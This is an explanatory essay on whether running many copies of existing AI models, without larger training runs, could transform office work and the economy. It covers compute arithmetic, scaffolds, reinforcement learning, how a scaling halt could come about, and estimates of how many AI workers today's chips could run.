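# Could many copies of today's AI transform the economy without larger training runs?

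## The claim that copies of existing AI would be enough

A company trains an AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, once, at great expense, and can then run it as often as it likes. Some researchers and management scholars conclude that running more copies of existing systems and learning how to use them would be enough to remake much of office work, or even the whole economy, without anyone training a better system. Others, including many who expect AI to do most work eventually, think this would require stronger systems, which only larger training runs or new methods could produce.

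The dispute is about what would happen in a scaling halt, in which the largest training runs stop growing but companies keep using existing models and adding chips to run them. Such a halt could well happen. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in a June 2025 essay for his AI podcast, the Dwarkesh Podcast, that the computation in the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that chips, electricity and money cannot sustain that pace beyond this decade.

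### Training once, running many times

A language model combines a fixed sequence of calculations with a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the results depend on. A training run is the computation that finds good values for the weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and computers measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of pieces of text. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks correctly, such as writing a program that passes its tests. The result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and every copy performs as well as the original.

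Running a trained model to do work goes by the name of inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A common rule of thumb puts inference at two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, and training at six, since training also has to work out how to change each weight. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text:

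training run ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

inference ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Using it to write a 500-word page, or about 670 tokens, takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, one 45-billionth as many. These estimates leave out the reward-based stages of training and the extra computation for long documents, but both are far too small to close the gap. A popular model can still use more computation in service than it took to train. In this example, the totals are equal once all the copies together have processed 30 trillion tokens.

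Training and inference run on much the same hardware, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). An inference chip is a chip used to run models for users. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI observed in March 2025 that companies commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. Those few dozen GPUs can handle many separate sessions at once, and each session is one copy when counting workers.

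Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that AI has increasing returns to scale. Leaving price effects aside, twice the computation can run twice as many copies and so produce twice the output. A company that also puts some of the extra computation into training gets better copies, so its returns grow faster than its spending. If scaling halted, the company would gain only from running more copies.

The number of copies a data centre can run also depends on how much computation each one uses. Developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each request. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that if performance depends on this extra computation, each copy takes up more hardware and fewer can run at once.

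Much of the debate concerns agents. An agent is a model whose output controls other software, such as a web browser or a file system. The software returns the results as new text, and the model continues until it has finished the task. *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, a March 2026 post in Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, gives an everyday example. Mollick messaged Anthropic's Claude from his phone, asking it to check whether a graph in a recent presentation was up to date. The agent opened the file and searched his computer for newer data. Given a link to a more recent paper, it downloaded the paper, clipped out the new graph and put it on the slide. It got slightly stuck once, when a website blocked a download.

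### Who makes the claim

Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two researchers at Anthropic, made this claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025. Bricken supposed that AI progress stalls completely and that the models stay "really spiky", strong at some things and weak at others. Even then, Bricken argued, white-collar tasks are so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that "we should expect to see them automated within the next five years". Bricken added that this would hold even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that the expense would be trivial next to the salaries at stake. Douglas also said that the economic value comes from inference, so countries without leading AI companies should secure chips to run models on, even if they never train any.

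Douglas added the condition that developers must have enough of the right kinds of data. When Patel asked what that meant, Douglas talked about training on "every screen in America" and about rewards for outcomes that are easy to judge, such as whether a website works and whether people like it. So Bricken and Douglas assumed that the algorithms would stay fixed but the weights would change, because they expected developers to keep training models of the existing kind on one job after another. The claim that copies of today's weights would automate office work without further training is stronger than theirs.

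News coverage mixed up two claims. Douglas had also forecast a "drop-in white collar worker", a system that an employer can slot into a job like a new hire, as very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined in five". That forecast did not assume that AI progress would stall. Bricken added that assumption later, for the claim about automating tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that Douglas expected the drop-in worker even if progress stalled, and printed the phrase as a "drop in white-collar workers", which reads as a fall in employment.

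Mollick makes a more modest claim, over a longer period. In a post on X in March 2026, reproduced in gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026), Mollick wrote that if AI development stopped right then "it would still transform a substantial portion of white collar work, often unrecognizably". Mollick allowed five to ten years for people to work out how to use the technology in each industry despite the models' limitations. A few months earlier, Mollick had told Knowledge at Wharton that development could stop and there would still be ten years of disruption. Mollick could be right even if Bricken is wrong, because work that changes beyond recognition may still employ the same people.

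Mollick's main evidence is a gap between what models can do and what people get out of them. Most users reach AI through a chatbot, often a free one with a weaker model, and One Useful Thing describes chatbots as a bad way to get real work done. If so, better interfaces would feel like better models. But Mollick has also pointed out that AI companies are building consulting arms to install their own products, which suggests that deployment is not easy. In Fortune (2026), Mollick wondered why models good enough to destroy all white-collar jobs could not help with that too. This weakens Bricken's five-year timeline more than Mollick's ten-year one.

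AM (2022) raised this question before ChatGPT was released, in *How much white collar work could be automated using existing ML models?*, posted that May on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI. AM imagined that progress stopped immediately, leaving the text models GPT-3 and PaLM, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2, and a few others. Companies would sell access to all of them and let customers train them further on their own data. Start-ups would have a few years to build tools for copywriters, support agents and designers, and competition would push prices down to a small multiple of the computing cost. AM asked whether this would automate 1%, 10% or 30% of office hours, and guessed that the models might already have added several percentage points to global GDP, though the gain would take years to appear.

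A user named Dagon replied that the effect would be a few percent over a few years. Dagon argued that most of the value in office work lies in judgement and in knowing who stands behind a piece of work. Dagon expected AI to mainly improve the less valuable outputs, and workers to shift from producing them to sorting through them. AM answered that office workers spend much of their time on work that can be automated, and could spend the hours they save on the valuable part.

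Daniel Kokotajlo thought AM's guess might be far too low. He imagined a government paying a million people to predict random internet text all day. GPT-3 would have taken all their jobs, because its developers had trained it for that task. Perhaps models were mediocre at paid work only because nobody had yet trained them on a trillion examples of it. Bricken and Douglas made much the same argument three years later. Nobody can check the 2022 answers, because better models arrived before the old ones had spread. Every later version of the claim has the same problem, since "existing AI" refers to stronger models each year.

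### The opposing view

Opponents hold that existing models lack abilities that no number of copies would supply. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a camp that expects AI to replace much white-collar labour within roughly a decade, but even this camp assumes that AI will become more capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil places in a more patient camp, expect change to take several decades, because the models are brittle and make things up and because firms reorganise slowly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was also sceptical of massive white-collar automation without further progress. In a 2025 comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt noted that agents working alone on software could not yet match a person given three hours. Bricken told Patel that artificial general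 intelligence, a larger goal, requires a bigger model and more inference. Models have improved greatly since then, but doubts remain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report by Kelly Hong in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met its standard for an employee. That is one employer's standard, and a model that falls short of it can still do a good deal of useful work.

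### How large a change counts as transformative

The internet is the least demanding benchmark in this debate. Patel reports hearing that today's systems would be "far more economically transformative than the internet" even without further progress, and rejects the idea because models do not learn on the job as people do. The comparison has no number attached, and it may be a lower standard than it seems. US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a period that includes the internet's whole history, so a technology could match the internet without visibly changing the growth rate.

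Karnofsky (2016) sets a far higher bar in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Readers tend to underestimate how large such a transition would be. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects, however, that it is far from obvious what a change on that scale would consist of.

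Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in several ways. One is to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. Surveillance or autonomous weapons would also count if they drove a transition of that size. Another way is to be able to perform tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, worldwide. The AI must be able to do these tasks unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Because this last test concerns ability, a model could pass it before firms used it much. But a model whose work people have to check would fail, and the test covers farming, building and nursing as well as office work.

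Other writers define the term by growth. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, ten times the world's average since 1900. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for systems that raise world growth to between 20% and 30% a year. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, apply the word to slower growth. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year.

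| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Source of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | US average over 150 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | World average since 1900 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | Extreme scenario of Jones and colleagues |
| 20% | 4 years | 6 times | Lower end of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | Explosive growth in Davidson |

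The growth thresholds are especially hard to reach if scaling halts. A technology that no longer improves raises the level of output, but it stops adding to growth once it has spread everywhere, unless the copies themselves build ever more chips and factories, as in models of explosive growth. If existing AI doubled world output over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 3%, growth would average 10.4% a year for the decade. That would easily surpass the internet threshold, but it would fall short of 15% and far short of 30%, and whether it surpassed the industrial revolution would be debatable. If existing AI added only 5% to output over the same ten years, it would raise growth by half a percentage point a year, close to the modest scenario of Jones and colleagues. Even the internet threshold would then be debatable, and the others would be out of reach.

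### From copies to output

Getting from a number of copies to a verdict takes six quantities:

- copies: how many AI workers the available chips can run, where one AI worker is enough inference to do what a person does in a working day, on tasks within the model's ability
- share of work: the part of all working hours that goes to such tasks
- success rate: how often an attempt is good enough to use
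- checking cost: the human time spent on review, as a share of the time the task takes by hand
- effect on output: how much more the economy produces with the hours it saves
- years to spread: how long firms need to adopt the systems and reorganise around them

This chain is a bookkeeping device, not a published model. It shows where a large number of copies can shrink to a small economic effect. Suppose a person checks every result and redoes the whole task by hand whenever the AI fails. If the AI's success rate is p and checking takes c hours, a one-hour task takes c + (1 − p) hours of human time on average, a saving of p − c hours. With a success rate of 80% and a checking time of 0.3 hours, the AI saves half an hour, but it saves nothing at the same success rate if checking takes 0.8 hours.

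Suppose also that such tasks fill 40% of all working hours and that there are enough copies to attempt all of them. The economy then saves 20% of its hours. If people use those hours just as productively elsewhere, output rises by a quarter, because four fifths of the labour can now produce what all of it did before. This adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years, or about 0.7 if spread over thirty. These inputs are all invented, and it is optimistic to assume that people would use the saved hours just as productively.

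The quantities also affect one another. Longer computation on each task may raise the success rate, but then the same chips can run fewer copies. Further training on particular jobs, which Bricken, Douglas and Kokotajlo all counted on, would raise the share of work the models can do and perhaps the success rate. Dagon's point about trust concerns checking, and Mollick's forecast mostly concerns how many years the technology takes to spread. Extra chips raise only the number of copies, and in the example above they stop helping once there are enough copies to attempt the 40% of work that the models can do.

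## What could still improve if training runs stopped growing

AI systems would keep improving for a while after the largest training runs stopped growing. How much they would improve depends on what exactly stops, and people use "stalling" to mean at least three different things.

In the strictest version of this scenario, nobody trains a model again, and improvement comes only from better software around the models, better instructions, and letting them compute for longer. Mollick's forecast assumes something close to this. In a looser version, no training run exceeds the largest so far, but developers keep adjusting existing models through fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model when it completes tasks correctly). Bricken and Douglas assumed this version on the Dwarkesh Podcast, as did AM in 2022. In the loosest version,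 researchers also find better algorithms that get more out of the same amount of training compute, so new models still replace old ones. Patel, in the June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, expected progress after 2030 to come mostly from better algorithms, and to slow as researchers used up the easy ideas.

Some of the disagreement comes from mixing these up. Greenblatt doubted that massive white-collar automation would come without further progress, but he seems to count better reinforcement learning as progress. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would fix the podcast-editing problems Patel had complained about, which puts him nearer to Bricken than his main claim suggests. Patel does disagree with Bricken, though. Even granting the extra data, Patel expected less than 25% of white-collar employment to disappear, because the models would not build up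 context on the job.

### Better tools and scaffolds

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It connects the model to its tools, stores notes and controls when the agent stops. Better scaffolds can raise performance even if the model's weights stay the same.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common measure for gains of this kind. If a model trained with C operations uses a technique, and a model without it would need C′ training operations to reach the same score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, the small model Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and it beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more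 than 20. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5.

| Technique | Changes the weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original run | Inference cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | No | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
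| Agent that searches through attempts | No | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Yes | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | Yes | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Rating 100 candidate answers | Yes | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |

All three techniques that don't change the weights make each answer at least five times as expensive. Two of the three that do change the weights add nothing to the running cost. Freezing all training, including these small rounds, would therefore hurt more than their size suggests.

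A larger training run tends to help with everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A gain of 5 on some tasks is therefore not the same as a year of progress, even though Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Current products already use tools and reason step by step, so the same gains can't be counted again after training runs stop growing.

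Newer measurements start from models that have most of this built in. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), each of six frontier models repeatedly revised its own scaffold while its weights stayed fixed. Their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points, with an average of 7.3. The difference between a good and a bad scaffold can be larger. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace, with five models and three scaffolds, in which the choice of scaffold changed the same model's score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, by up to 28 points. Only a firm with a poor scaffold could gain that much.

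*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues used software to automatically improve a bare programming scaffold. Adding long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and adding tools raised it by 3.3, while changing only the standing instructions lowered it by 2.3. The same study notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold already solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. It suggests that returns diminish as scaffolds become more complex, but this is an intuition that nobody has yet measured properly. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) offers a related hypothesis that gains level off with a given set of tools and that a new kind of tool raises the limit.

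Some of the diminishing is plain arithmetic, which *TransHarness* (2026) sets out. Let p be the success rate before a change, r the share of failures that the new scaffold rescues, and q the share of successes that it spoils:

gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

Suppose a new scaffold fixes 30% of a model's failures but breaks 5% of its successes. A model that succeeds 50% of the time gains 12.5 percentage points, one that succeeds 80% of the time gains 2, and one that succeeds 90% of the time loses 1.5. The more often a model already succeeds, the smaller the share of its successes a new scaffold can break and still help overall.

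A model can also do better when a stronger model writes its scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models improved GPT-5.4-mini's score by 0.31 on one platform, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds it wrote itself. If training runs stopped growing, the best models could still write scaffolds for weaker, cheaper ones, but scaffolds for the best models would have to come from those models themselves and from human engineers.

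A gain of 7 points is useful but modest. If the benchmark gain carried over to ordinary work, it would raise the saving on a one-hour task from 0.5 to 0.57 hours in the earlier example, where a model succeeds 80% of the time and checking takes 0.3 hours.

### Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produced much of the progress of 2025, both by improving answers of a given length and by teaching models to make good use of much longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separated these effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with the earlier model that Anthropic had presumably started from. He plotted the new model's scores against the length of its output and looked at how far the old model fell below that line. That gap is the gain from reinforcement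 learning at a given length, and the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

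On the first test, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens, and so about 30 times the computation. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning. They credited reinforcement learning with everything the new model gained when its long reasoning was off, but they noted that even then it wrote about twice as much as the old model. Ord's correction seems right to me, though it covers only one pair of models from one company. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the whole gain from reasoning on these three tests at about 10 in Davidson's unit.

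This may not make ability permanently expensive. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that longer tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take more human hours. The AI's usefulness depends on its cost as a share of the cost of a person. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 left that share about the same, but illustrates the point with invented data.

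Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December 2025. Because that saving came from a newer model, costs would fall more slowly if training stopped entirely. Only cheaper chips and more efficient inference software would still reduce them. If training continued, developers could also teach small models to imitate large ones.

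Existing models could reason for even longer, but the returns diminish. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) tracked models on 71 fixed tasks as they received more computation. The share of models that still improved was 35 percentage points lower in the last stretch of added computation than in the first. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of extra computation. Models with frozen weights cannot gain more abilities this way.

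It is less clear how much could be gained from further training. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that Ord read this off a few points on charts without numbers on one axis, and that better methods have since probably improved the returns. Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total compute at first because it made up a tiny part of training. Once it takes half of all training compute, ten times more of it makes the whole run 5.5 times as large, which a halt would rule out.

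Training for particular jobs needs much less. Microsoft already offers to train models on a customer's own workflows, according to *Building a hill-climbing machine*, a promotional announcement from Microsoft AI. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice using web browsers and Excel. So the job-by-job approach that Bricken had in mind is under way. Patel takes the need for it as a sign that the models are still far from learning as people do.

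### Better algorithms on the same compute

Algorithms could in principle make up for a lack of larger runs, but finding better ones also takes computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this into a model of the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Efficiency improves as researchers run experiments, which take an amount of compute E:

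yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times E's rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections, in which spending growth slows after about 2028, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

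If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have recently become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If we set β to 1 for simplicity, five years of flat compute would make algorithms about 7 times as efficient, compared with about 525 times if the old trend had continued.

The evidence for the model is limited. The paper tested one of the model's predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a good fit that levelled off somewhat at the top, which it did not treat as decisive. The model also assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, holds back new algorithms, which rules out the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement.

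E could also keep growing even if the largest training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If companies kept buying chips to serve customers, they could use some of those chips for experiments, and algorithms would improve faster than in the example above.

### How a halt could come about

Training runs were still growing as of December 2026, so every claim about a world where they stop is conditional. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Microsoft's models grew too. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with one trillion weights, and Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops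 Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* reports that the company had one with three trillion by November.

Growth in training runs came closest to stopping in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed and GPT-5 broke the pattern of each generation using about a hundred times the compute of the last. Models still improved, largely through reinforcement learning. This gives some reason to expect progress from further training alone, but reinforcement learning was then growing from a very small base, and total compute was still rising fast.

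Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors unsure of the returns will fund perhaps a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Starting from OpenAI's $15 billion of hardware in 2025, hardware would then grow about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.2.

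Training runs would still grow, but more slowly. The slowdown may be smaller than Epoch AI expected, because some data centres can be built quickly. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can also keep enlarging training runs for a year or two by using a bigger share of their existing chips for them. They have less room to make runs last longer. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects that runs could stop getting longer around 2027.

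A loss of investment would stop the growth of training runs more abruptly. Such a loss did not look imminent in 2026, when the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August, by Epoch AI's count. If investors pulled out, companies would probably buy fewer inference chips too, so the number of copies would grow more slowly just when the argument depends on having more of them. Long construction times would also slow the growth in copies.

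A political decision best fits the assumption that training runs stop growing while the number of AI copies keeps increasing. Governments could forbid training runs above a certain size, as some advocates of a pause want, but let companies add chips for inference. The wording of the rule would determine whether fine-tuning and research on algorithms could continue.

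## Counting the AI workers that existing chips can run

More copies help only if there are chips to run them on. Published estimates of how many AI workers the chips can support range from about 100,000 to 8 billion. The range is wide partly because some estimates cover one company's chips in 2025 and others cover all the chips the world is likely to make by the end of 2027. The estimates also use very different figures for how much computation a day's work takes. For today's models doing long, complicated work, a reasonable estimate is 10 to 100 million AI workers at the end of 2026. Each matches a person's daily work only on tasks the model can already do.

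### OpenAI's chips in 2025

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number needed to do a day's human work. It starts with OpenAI's hardware, measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Using press reports, it estimates that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for customers.

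An H100 can do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations (FLOP) a second, so 480,000 of them could in theory do about 8 × 10²⁵ a day. In practice the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Denain and colleagues assumed that they reach 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. They guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips can produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

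An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens if the average message is 4,000 tokens long. Customers who connect their own software to the model might add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. One approach starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would supply 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, but their relative value varies a lot by task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use, but it needs many more than a person to fix a program.

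The other answer uses tests by METR, a research group that gives AI models software tasks and records how long people take to do them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would supply 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining both conversions, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million people. The METR conversion deserves more weight than the one based on thinking speed because it measures the tokens a model used to finish actual tasks, though these were all software tasks. OpenAI was already using most of the tokens counted in the estimate to answer ChatGPT's users, so it would have had to cut off customers or add chips to employ the workers elsewhere.

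OpenAI had increased its total to 1.74 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and used about 900,000 for research and development. That leaves roughly 840,000 for inference, enough to run about 12 million workers at the earlier estimate's number of workers per chip. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple in 2026, which would raise the number of workers to around 40 million if the company divides its chips in the same way and its models need as much computation per workday as GPT-5 did. If OpenAI stopped all training and experiments, it could use its research chips for inference too and run roughly twice as many workers.

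### Comparing AI workers with brains

Some earlier estimates divide the available computation by the human brain's estimated computation, about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, instead of counting tokens. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, which would match only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times larger. A 500-fold gap would fit an estimate of 50 million, which is closer to the result from thinking speed alone.

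The methods give different counts because they assign each worker a different amount of computation. A brain does 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in 24 hours. If 7 million AI workers share 10²⁵ FLOP, each gets about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Part of the difference arises because the brain-based method includes each worker's sixteen hours of sleep and leisure. Counting only the eight working hours would raise the brain-based count to about 350,000.

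But most of the gap remains, because the two methods estimate different things. The brain method is a guess at how much compute it would take to run a system that can do everything a person can. The token method measures how much compute existing models use on tasks they can already do, which is the right measure if the models stop improving. It doesn't cover the tasks they fail at, which they may be unable to do with any amount of compute.

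### What the world's newest chips could produce

One estimate of the world's supply is much larger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens per second Nvidia's 3.4 million newest chips, known as Blackwell, could have produced at the end of 2025, when they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token.

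The answer depends on how much text the model has to keep in view. A model first reads its whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, along with stored data about the text so far. Suppose a rack of 72 chips handles B requests together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Before allowing for real-world inefficiencies, Epoch AI calculates that the whole batch takes about

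the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The first expression is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. Fetching the weights a thousand times, once for each token of output, takes 869 milliseconds however many requests share the rack. Extra copies therefore add little time until about 870 are running at once. After that, arithmetic takes longer than moving data, and adding copies only slows the others down. With 25,000 tokens of input, the chips reach that point at about 130 copies.

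Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware, which lowered its estimate for a rack of the older Blackwell chips to about 400,000 tokens a second on short requests. The table shows the totals for all the racks in tokens per second and converts them to workers by multiplying by the 86,400 seconds in a day and dividing by the 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday from METR's tasks.

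| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Workers at 8 million tokens a day | Workers at 0.8 million tokens a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 216 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 5 million | 54 million |

The full range, from 5 million to 2 billion workers, is too wide to be very useful. For long tasks, the cautious choice is the bottom row, with 5 to 54 million workers. The top row describes short exchanges, such as a question to a chatbot, whereas an agent doing a day's work has to keep rereading files, instructions and its own earlier steps. Epoch AI uses 25,000 tokens as the average input for a programming agent and notes that long sessions easily reach several hundred thousand.

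These figures combine the tokens per workday from GPT-5 with the speed of Kimi K2.6. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so the mismatch is tolerable, but both are well behind the best models of late 2026. A larger model would need more computation per token, though it might finish a task in fewer tokens. The calculation also assumes that every Blackwell chip runs at full load day and night, with none left for research or ordinary chatbot users.

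Other simplifications make the count too low. The calculation leaves out the remaining 60% of the world's computing power. It also assumes that chips process all 128,000 tokens of input again for every 1,000 tokens of output, but a provider can keep the processed text in memory between an agent's steps and avoid much of that work.

### What an AI workday costs

At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, having the AI do a task that takes a person an hour costs $1 to $10. Epoch AI compares this with the $50 to $100 that a software engineer might earn in an hour.

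Newer models are not always cheaper. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, cost about $30 per million output tokens, so a workday's tokens would cost $24 to $240. At Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million, they would cost $3 to $32.

Counting only the text that AI agents write understates their cost, because they read much more than they write. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites figures from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In an eight-hour run, an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote about half a million. The run cost $123, about 7% of the roughly $1,855 cost of each human expert. Storing processed text between steps could have reduced the agent's cost further.

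Milkweed also reports that more than 80% of the successful runs in METR's study cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would have cost. This comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs. If a model succeeds half the time, each success costs twice as much, not counting the time people need to find out which runs failed.

Even so, the price of AI could rise severalfold before people became cheaper for the tasks AI can do. The number of AI workers would then depend more on how many chips exist than on what employers will pay.

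### How many office workers this could match

Milkweed argues that even if language models could do every office task tomorrow, existing chips could replace only about 1% of the world's roughly one billion office workers. It equates $80 of AI use in METR's study with 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 per hour of labour. It assumes that $6 is the price of half an hour on an H100 at Amazon's rates. Four million H100-equivalents, Nvidia's estimated total at the end of 2024, could then do 8 million hours of human work every hour.

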